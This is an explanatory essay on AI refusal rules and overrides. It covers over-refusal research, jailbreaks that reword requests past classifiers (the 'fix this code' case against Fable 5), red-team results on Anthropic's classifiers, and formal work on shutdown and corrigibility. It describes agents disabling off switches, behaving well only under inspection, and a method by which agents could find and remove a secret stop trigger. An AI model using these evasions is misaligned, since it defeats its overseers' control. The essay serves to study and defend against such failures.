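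Then the attacker could change the records themselves to show the approval as revoked. The agents stopped in 93% to 100% of the document tasks. Xiao counts this as correct behaviour, since an agent should stop when the official record shows that approval has been revoked. Whoever protects the records has to prevent attackers from steering the agent this way, because the agent has nothing better to check the records against.

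Verification also depends on having records to check against. Xiao supplied accurate labels and a clean official record for each task. A company might have these for its own documents, but a system that answers questions from the open web often has neither. The second check on refusals may have done so little against TabooRAG because it had no independent record that could expose the fake document.

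### Over-refusal and alarming words

Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request *over-refusal*, and it can happen without an attacker. The benchmark paper *1GC-7RC* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the files in its own workspace for suspicious code from a stranger and refused to edit them. Every agent's instructions then had to include a note explaining that the files belonged to it.

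One cause is that models learn to associate particular words with refusal. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) gives the example of "kill", which can make a model refuse a request regardless of what the rest of it says. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains how harmless wording also becomes linked to refusal. Suppose the training data pairs a refusal with a request for help making a video with fake customer testimonials. The model should learn to refuse the deception, but training also links refusal to the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" in the request.

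To test the explanation, the researchers took harmful requests from the training data and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part. Before safety training, an open version of Llama 3 refused about 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, it refused 71%. The researchers then reworded the requests in three stages, each further from the original, and the model refused 71%, 64% and 45% at the successive stages.

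Xue and colleagues' repair adds the cleaned-up requests to the training data with helpful answers. Adding 248 of these worked better than adding about 22,000 general examples. Refusals of school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%, though the model still refused 59% of a set of harmless requests chosen to sound harmful. The repair also made the model less safe, as attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 2% to 8% of the time on three tests, up from at most 1.4%. The researchers used small models that they had trained heavily to refuse, so commercial models will have less extreme rates.

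*Addition by Subtraction* reports that most models refuse more harmless requests as they get better at refusing harmful ones. Comparisons between models don't always show this trade-off. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, tested 13 models as agents in long conversations and recorded over-refusals separately from correct refusals. Both can use the same words, but a refusal is an over-refusal only if the rules of the task allowed the action. In their preliminary results, GPT-5.6 Sol had an over-refusal rate of 7% and an unsafe-action rate of 2%. Mistral Large 3 had the worst rates on both measures, at 33% and 58%.

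The two findings are compatible. Making a given model more reluctant will usually make it refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike, but a model that is better at telling them apart can refuse fewer harmless requests and also comply with fewer harmful ones. Adding only a stern instruction makes a model more reluctant, as Xiao's results for GPT-5.4 show, rather than more discerning.

### How far a trained refusal resembles a fixed rule

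A trained refusal has no exact trigger. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, refusals fell gradually as the wording changed, while a filter that compares strings would have stopped matching at the first altered character. Refusals also depend on context. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that read images and text and found that they refused fewer harmful requests when they had tools. For commercial models, the average rate of failing to refuse rose from 22.1% to 26.3%.

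The planner can also overcome a trained refusal, at least sometimes, whereas KataGo's search could not overcome the ban on passing. In Xiao's document tasks, the same models that had stopped at a false notice mostly continued working once their instructions told them to check it. They needed a reason to question the notice and something to check it against.

Xiao's caution-first instruction is closer to an override rule than the refusals models learn in training are, because it has a stated trigger (any sign of risk) and a stated response. DeepSeek sometimes applied it almost mechanically, stopping even after finding that the records contradicted the warning. But the instruction worked through the model's reasoning, so the model could interpret it differently from one task to the next, whereas a script that ended the run whenever the word "hold" appeared would apply the same test every time.

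These differences may not matter much to an attacker. A notice that stops 44 out of 51 tasks is dependable enough to disrupt somebody's work, even if nobody can predict which seven it will fail to stop. An attacker can also exploit trained refusals more widely than Anthropic's test string, because a document that looks like a legal risk can stop models from several companies. To prevent this, each company would have to retrain its own model or change what the model checks before refusing.

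## Rewording requests so that a refusal rule does not fire

Users who want something that a guardrail forbids can keep the harmful aim but change the request until it lacks the features that trigger the rule. This is evading, unlike Xiao's false notices and the weapons text in malware, which made rules fire on legitimate work. A successful attempt to evade a language model's safeguards is called a *jailbreak*. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the company that set the rule, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user.

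Many jailbreaks unlock only one kind of answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, worry more about a *universal jailbreak*, which gets past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a field. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs every one to be right. The best attacker in their study got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A user could retry failed steps, so the real chance would be higher.

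### What each kind of rule misses

A keyword filter compares characters, so it misses any request that avoids the listed words. ChatGPT's name filter, for example, apparently missed a name that a user had encoded.

A classifier trained on labelled examples can recognise many wordings of the same request, but it is more likely to miss a request that resembles its harmless examples. Sharma and colleagues found that rephrasing harmful questions in innocent terms was one of the two most successful strategies against their classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers also scattered a request through harmless material, or got answers that looked innocent when a classifier checked them without the question.

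Trained refusals can also depend on style. The programmer Willison (2026) summarises research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who found that models infer the source of a text partly from its style. Rewriting the attack text in a different style cut its average success rate from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have seen almost no difference.

All these failures concern wording, and better training can reduce them because the harmful meaning is still somewhere in the conversation. A rule that judges likely use can fail even when the request is interpreted correctly. A security engineer and a burglar can use the same words to ask how a particular lock fails. The rule will treat them alike, and be wrong about one of them, unless it has information from outside the conversation, such as who the user is and what they have permission to do.

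### What Amazon tested on Fable 5

This problem became a political dispute in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers blocked many more harmless security requests than those on any earlier model, because Anthropic wanted to be surer of catching harmful ones.

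Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's refusals. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and she described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos 5 and a Claude Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable 5 produced patches. In several manual steps, the researchers turned the output into scripts for testing the patches.

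Anthropic goes slightly further, saying that in one case the model produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The two accounts may describe the same output, since security patches are often tested by trying the attack they should stop.

Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the early debate relied heavily on her account and Anthropic's. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome and had chosen her as a reviewer, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her.

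### What the government did

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about its findings on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

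The two sides disagree about what led to this. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when he refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down and received no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the official letter did not explain the security concern either. Semafor reported that officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group was already using the technique, but it was unclear what evidence they had.

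In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review, which he said this kind of letter did not require.

### Whether it was a jailbreak

Moussouris denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. They had asked the model to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, which defenders need every day. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. According to Kahn (2026), in *Fix this code*, the signatories argued that several other models, including Chinese ones, could review code similarly.

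Kahn also points out that the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use a list of repairs as a list of weaknesses.

Anthropic accepted that the technique had got past its classifiers but considered the result minor. The classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of requests they block even though most are probably harmless, and the company said Amazon's technique had reached only this band. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit.

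Whether this evaded the rule depends on what the rule was meant to stop. If Anthropic wanted to prevent anyone from using Fable 5 to find flaws in code, calling the job a repair evaded the rule. If it wanted to prevent attacks that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 could support, nothing forbidden happened, and the original refusal to review the code was a false positive. Anthropic's tests support the second reading for the flaws in Amazon's report. They are weaker evidence about what the technique could do on other code, because a test with known and planted flaws can't show whether Fable 5 would have found flaws that other models miss.

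### Where a line could go

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published the categories that its security classifiers use. Several concern *dual-use* work, which can serve both defence and attack.

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block it until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
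| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

A line is easiest to defend at the two ends of this table. Ransomware helps attackers far more than defenders, while fixing a known flaw does the reverse. Anthropic accepts that legitimate exploit development can't be distinguished from crime by its content, only by who is doing the work and with what authorisation.

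Finding flaws is harder to classify. Anthropic wants to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but a request to fix some code doesn't show how well hidden its flaws are, and the user may not know either. A classifier would have to judge this from the answer, and the right judgement changes as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it then would have been serious, but today it would give an attacker nothing because every scanner detects the flaw.

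Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks is based on the same reasoning. It rates a technique on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. A technique that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Amazon's finding would probably rate very low, though Anthropic drew up the scale after the dispute and would be grading its own product.

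### What the repair cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to find and fix security problems on its own initiative, report malicious use to the government, and contribute to standards for later models.

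The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had predicted this. She thought it would most hurt organisations that need AI's help but will never qualify for access to Mythos 5. On a later help page, Anthropic still told users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect high fallback rates on routine security tasks.

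Moussouris was therefore right that the repair would inconvenience defenders. She had also written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. The 99% figure does not necessarily contradict this, because it covers only the technique in the report, and an attacker who finds that technique blocked can look for another.

### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

Researchers often test a guardrail on a collection of known jailbreaks. These attacks succeeded against earlier models, but their designers didn't know about the new guardrail. Developers can also study the collection and train against it. A low success rate then shows that the guardrail stops known attacks, not that it would stop attacks designed against it. Similarly, retraining KataGo stopped the original cyclic attacker but not the attackers that trained against the new version.

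Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. They used four general methods, including automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Each method used the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that try to keep a model's attention on its user's instructions let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95% once an automated search adapted the attacks to them.

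Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. A guardrail that fails this test may still stop casual users, but a determined attacker needs to search only once if the result keeps working or if others share it.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic let people adapt their attacks, which makes the results more informative than those from a fixed set of attacks. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted subjects, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. With these examples, they trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model wrote them, so that the second classifier could stop an answer partway.

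The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants knew how the system was built and received some feedback on their attempts. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product.

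A later version was usable, but its main test was automated. This version cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons from 86% to below 5%. It raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The system that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks was an earlier version without the low refusal rate, so the two sets of results shouldn't be combined.

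Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four systems that refused few enough requests for ordinary use. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Attacks found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, older system = 100 |
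|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks on requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Internal probe first, stronger classifier if needed | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. No attack had done this against the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The questions and the guarded models differed, but a classifier designed to refuse less can be expected to let more attacks through.

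The older system checked questions and answers separately, so it could miss harmful answers that looked harmless without the question. The next design reads both together. This takes more compute, which the last two designs offset by sending only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. The final design starts with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it processes text. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier. Many false positives are acceptable at this stage because a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal.

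The savings in computing are large and well supported. The improvement in robustness is less certain because it rests on so few successes. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average. Treating attempts as independent, the chance of seeing one or none would be

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12.

The better result could therefore be partly luck. The bounty programme also missed universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, which expert attackers outside the programme found using substantial effort and automated tools.

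Evading a classifier can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of disguise on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with one kind and 49% with the other. A wrong answer about chemistry is of little use to a novice, but the gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

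### A detector that switches on a refusal

The systems above block a request or stop an answer after the classifier fires. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) instead tried making the model itself refuse. A linear probe, which requires very little computation, scores each request once. If the score is too high, the system adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity for the whole answer. The pattern is the average difference between the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, and adding it pushes the model towards refusing.

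On Falcon-Mamba-7B, a small open model, this defence cut the success rate of one known attack from 98% to 5%. The researchers then let an attacker adjust its text against the defence. The probe fired on all 100 attacked requests, and the defence cut the success rate from 15% to 1%. This is a better test than a fixed set of attacks, but an attack that succeeds only 15% of the time without the defence is not very strong. The same adaptive attack did weaken the probe on a transformer, the type of network behind most widely used language models.

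Bosco and Srinivasan also found that their system did no better than a rule that returned a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fired, so the probe provided all the protection. A more sophisticated response doesn't help if the request evades the probe. The researchers present their method mainly as evidence that different types of model represent refusal similarly, and they accept that it does not strengthen the defence.

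False positives would also limit the probe's use. In a separate comparison, the researchers set their detectors to flag 5% of harmless requests, which is common in research but a hundred times the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's newest classifiers refused.

### Exchanging one error for the other

A classifier usually gives each request a score for how harmful it looks, and the designers choose the score at which the rule fires. A *loose* trigger fires at a low score, and a *tight* one fires only at a higher score. Moving between them trades false positives for false negatives, but doesn't make the classifier any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

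The numbers in this table are invented. They assume 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones.

| Classifier and trigger | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Share of blocked requests that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, loose | 1,600 | 2 | 6% |
| Ordinary classifier, medium | 700 | 7 | 12% |
| Ordinary classifier, tight | 230 | 16 | 27% |
| Better classifier, medium | 230 | 2 | 30% |

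Harmful requests are so rare that most of the blocked requests in every row are harmless. Even with the better classifier, a user who gets a refusal is much more likely to be honest than malicious.

The loose trigger is the easiest to set off deliberately, because it fires on the widest range of harmless text, while the tight trigger is the easiest to evade. Suppose an attacker rewords a request 50 times, and each version has the same independent chance of getting through as an ordinary harmful request. At least one version is almost certain to get past the tight trigger. The loose trigger misses only 2% of harmful requests, but the chance that at least one version gets past it is still 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Rewordings are not really independent, and a company can suspend an account after repeated blocks, but a 2% miss rate gives much less protection against someone who can keep trying.

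Fable 5's refusal triggers were very broad at first. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on one independent test of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that helping someone make a biological weapon could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier, so professional researchers need another route.

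This looks like a move to the last row of the table, where harmless users benefit and evasion gets no easier. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research. But the announcement doesn't give the miss rate before or after the change, so some of the 85% could come from a narrower trigger.

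## Whether to show the planner the rule, hide it, randomise it or keep it fixed

Retraining a classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, changes a rule's trigger. Designers can also keep the trigger but change who can predict it. They can include the rule in the planner's predictions or leave it out, keep the trigger secret from outsiders, or make the rule fire only some of the time. Or they can keep the rule fixed and public, and accept that some people will exploit it.

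### A model of overridden actions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, scoring its actions with a number called the reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process. In a state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, receives a reward R(*s*, *a*) and moves to a new state *s*′ with probability P_S(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). A discount factor γ < 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent's *policy* π gives the probability π(*a* | *s*) of choosing action *a* in state *s*.

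This model assumes that whatever the agent chooses will happen. Langlois and Everitt dropped that assumption in their *Modified-Action Markov Decision Process*, which consists of

(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ).

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The new part is P_A(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that action *a* is actually taken in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. Without an override, this is just π(*a* | *s*). If a rule forbids some actions, P_A is zero for those, and the probabilities of the others rise in proportion until they add up to 1. For example, if a Go program's policy is to pass 90% of the time and play two other moves 6% and 4% of the time, then under a ban on passing it plays those moves 60% and 40% of the time.

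P_A depends on the agent's whole policy, not only on its choice in the current state, so the model can also represent a supervisor who examines how the agent would behave in other states before letting it continue.

### Which learning methods ignore the override

Many learning methods estimate Q(*s*, *a*), the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and continuing from there. This value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so the method has to assume something about the agent's next action. The usual assumptions all lead to the same best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process, but Langlois and Everitt showed that they can lead to different policies when a rule can change the action.

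| Objective | What the method assumes about the next action | Does it respond to the override? |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | The agent takes the best action available | No |
| Virtual policy value | The agent takes the action its own policy picks | No |
| Empirical policy value | The agent takes the action that the override lets through | Yes, but only to later overrides |
| Reward maximisation | Nothing, because it compares the total rewards of whole policies | Yes |

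The Bellman optimality equation is

Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max Q(*s*′, *a*′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over all next actions *a*′. P_A appears nowhere in it. Its solutions are therefore exactly the best policies for the same surroundings with no override at all. Q-learning, a widely used method, works this way. If a rule replaces "turn left" with "stop", Q-learning updates its estimate for stopping, which is what happened, and leaves its estimate for turning left alone. It never learns that choosing left leads to a stop.

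The virtual policy value replaces the maximum with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, and gives the same result. The empirical policy value draws the next action from P_A instead. An agent that learns this way expects future overrides but chooses its current action as if that action could not be overridden. For some override rules, these equations have no solution.

Evolution strategies are a form of reward maximisation that tries many variations of a policy and favours those that earn the most reward. If getting around the override increases reward, the variations that do so will score well, even if the method has no representation of the override.

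An agent can get around an override by moving to states where the rule interferes less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that the rule doesn't fire, for example by appearing harmless under inspection. Reward maximisation gives an agent reason to do both, while the empirical policy value encourages only the first.

Langlois and Everitt used causal diagrams to identify these incentives. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) casts doubt on this method by showing that one diagram can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the modeller interprets it. The results about which methods ignore overrides are more reliable because they follow from the equations.

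### An agent that behaves well under inspection

Langlois and Everitt tested the methods in a small artificial environment. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, but the environment sends it to the other one 10% of the time. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns one point more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

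The agents learned the same policies in all 100 training runs. The averages in the last column of the table follow from the rewards and the 10% swaps.

| Learning method | Place chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
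| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

(Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa learn the virtual and empirical policy values.)

The method that earned the most produced the most worrying agent, which behaved well when the supervisor tested it and exploited the flaw in the scoring afterwards. Q-learning did worst by its own score, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable here, because designers can see from its repeated failures under inspection that their scoring is flawed.

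Two further tests used simple grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky on its way to a goal, but many of its later moves would then be random. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa mostly left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Those trained with Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Each method either accounted for interference in both tests or ignored it in both.

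A designer who can tell the two kinds of interference apart can handle both correctly. If the training record shows the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when the interference depends on the agent's choice in the current state, so it would not work for the supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

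### When the agent should avoid the trigger

A planner that can't predict the rule fails to avoid its bad responses, as in the example of paths A and B. A planner that can predict it may gain a reason to avoid the trigger. Designers want this for some rules. KataGo should avoid positions in which its ban on passing will lose the game, and a car that expects to freeze in a narrow lane should take a wider street. But avoiding the trigger defeats the purpose of other rules. An agent should not dodge its off switch or reword a forbidden command until the filter misses it. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool the trained filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

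Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied rules that the agent should not learn to avoid. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. An attempt to fetch a box therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay inside even though its owners would rather it fetched boxes.

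"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as *safely interruptible* if, however often people have interrupted it, it learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property. Ordinary Sarsa doesn't, because it learns from the actions actually taken, but a small change to its update rule fixes this.

The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions can't work every time during learning. In one schedule, an interruption after *t* steps takes effect with probability 1 − 1/log *t*. After a million steps, about 7% of attempts to interrupt the agent would still fail. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a robot near people.

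An agent that plans as if it will never be interrupted also prepares poorly for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of a robot whose owners switch it off at 2 a.m. every night. The robot should finish or secure its work beforehand without trying to prevent the shutdown. To do this, its planner has to know about the rule and have no reason to resist it.

### Making the agent indifferent

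Designers might try to keep a planner from interfering with its shutdown button by adjusting how much it values being shut down. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved that a planner that knows about the button will accept a loss to prevent a press if this value is too low, and to cause one if it is too high.

In an invented example, an agent's work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can cut that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but doing either reduces the value of its work to 9.

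| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5** | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | **15** | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Leaving the button alone is the agent's best choice only when shutting down is worth 10. If shutting down is worth 0, the agent prefers to prevent a press. If it is worth 20, the agent prefers to be shut down, and if it can't reach the button, it may do something harmful so that its programmers will press it. A better response protected the agent from opponents in the two-path example, but a response that is too good gives the agent a reason to trigger it.

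*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) gives a general way to find the middle value. The method takes the value of each outcome in which the event happens, subtracts the average value of those outcomes, and adds the average value of the outcomes in which it doesn't, so the agent expects the same value either way. Designers can apply this correction even if they don't fully understand the agent's other goals. Armstrong warns that an agent that can rewrite itself might undermine the correction.

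Indifference leaves other problems. According to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a naive version of it can still give an agent reason to choose a route that avoids the places where its button works. *Human Control* (2023) describes an indifferent agent that manipulates its operator before obeying the operator's instruction, with an outcome no better than if the agent had shut down. Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

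### Acting as if the override could not happen

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a related approach called *effective disbelief*. The agent behaves as if some event, such as an override, could never happen, though it may know perfectly well that it could. Let Z be the event, R the ordinary reward and *c* any constant. The designers replace R with

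R′ = I·*c* + (1 − I)·R,

where I is 1 if Z happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Z happens, the agent gets *c* whatever it did, so those outcomes can't affect its choices. Only the outcomes without Z matter. An agent that is certain a coin will never land heads would make the same choices.

Such an agent will bet against the event at any odds. Suppose somebody offers it 1 point for a ticket that pays the holder 100 if the override fires. The agent considers only the outcomes in which the override stays silent and the ticket pays nothing, so it sells. If the true chance of an override is 20%, the average result is

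1 − 0.2 × 100 = −19.

A buyer who controls the trigger can gain even more by buying tickets and then setting off the rule, taking 99 points from the agent each time. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof doesn't cover this case, because it requires that the agent's choices can't change the probability of Z, and here the buyer responds to a sale by firing the rule. An agent that really treated Z as impossible would keep selling. An agent with the reward R′ would sell only if *c* were worth more than its ordinary work, so the choice of *c* again determines whether it avoids or seeks the override.

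The difficulty with bets is more general. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that an agent can't robustly satisfy both a weak form of indifference to shutdown and a condition requiring it to bet sensibly when its choice doesn't affect the chance of shutdown. The ticket is such a bet when that chance is fixed at 20%.

Effective disbelief is therefore safest for agents that can't make contracts or other plans whose results depend heavily on the override. A warehouse robot can rarely sell insurance against its own shutdown, but it might still carry something fragile along a route where people often stop it.

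### Shields and the actions they permit

Shielding avoids some of these problems by changing which actions the planner can choose, not how much it values being stopped. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield can either limit a learner's options before it chooses or correct the choice afterwards. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear.

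Opening the valve could therefore add up to 6 litres before anyone can close it, if nothing flows out. That could raise the tank from 93 litres to 99, or from 94 to the limit, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues calculate such limits by treating control as a game in which the surroundings make the worst move that the designers' model allows. The shield removes exactly the actions after which the system could no longer guarantee avoiding a violation forever. For the tank, the game has 602 states.

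One way to show the planner the rule is to run the shield before the learner, so that the learner receives only permitted actions and can plan with them. This explains why, in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, agents trained with a shield did better than agents given one later.

If the shield corrects the learner's choices after the learner makes them, the designers have to decide how to reward a corrected choice. They can punish the unsafe choice, which discourages it but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. Or they can give it the reward earned by the safe action that replaced it, but then the learner has no reason to stop making unsafe choices, because the shield always corrects them. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

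A shield is already designed for the worst case its model allows, so an opponent whose moves fit the model can't steer the agent into breaking the safety requirement. But the guarantee doesn't cover the agent's other goals. Somebody who controls the taps could drain the tank until the shield forces the valve open, even when heating the water is expensive. The guarantee also fails if the model is wrong, for example if a faulty valve lets in 3 litres a second.

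### Secret triggers

Anthropic's test string was public, which made it easy to misuse. A developer could instead train a model to end its turn whenever a secret string appears anywhere in the text it is reading, then plant that string in files no agent should open, such as stored passwords or the settings of the agent's own test environment. An agent that opened one of these files would stop, even if it seemed to have good reasons to continue. Software that automatically tells agents to keep going couldn't restart it without clearing the conversation.

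Customers needn't know the trigger string, because its main use would be to limit the damage from an agent that got out of control inside the company. AI companies already keep many valuable secrets. The string should look like any other random identifier, since a descriptive name would reveal its purpose.

However, a hidden rule is hard to keep secret from someone who can experiment. Anyone with a file that stops the model can split it in half, test one half to learn which contains the trigger, and repeat. For a file of 1,024 lines, ten tests are enough to find the line that triggers the rule, and on average five of them stop the model. A single agent might never finish this search, because the first bad file would stop it. A group of agents could lose five members to the search, then use ordinary software to remove the trigger from files before the others read them.

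The developer could use several strings and change them often, but if the model learned them in training, changing them takes more training. A filter outside the model can switch to a new string in seconds, but an agent that can edit its own software might remove the filter. Using both would force an agent to defeat two mechanisms, but it would also create two triggers that might leak to malware authors, who could plant them in files to stop AI scanners.

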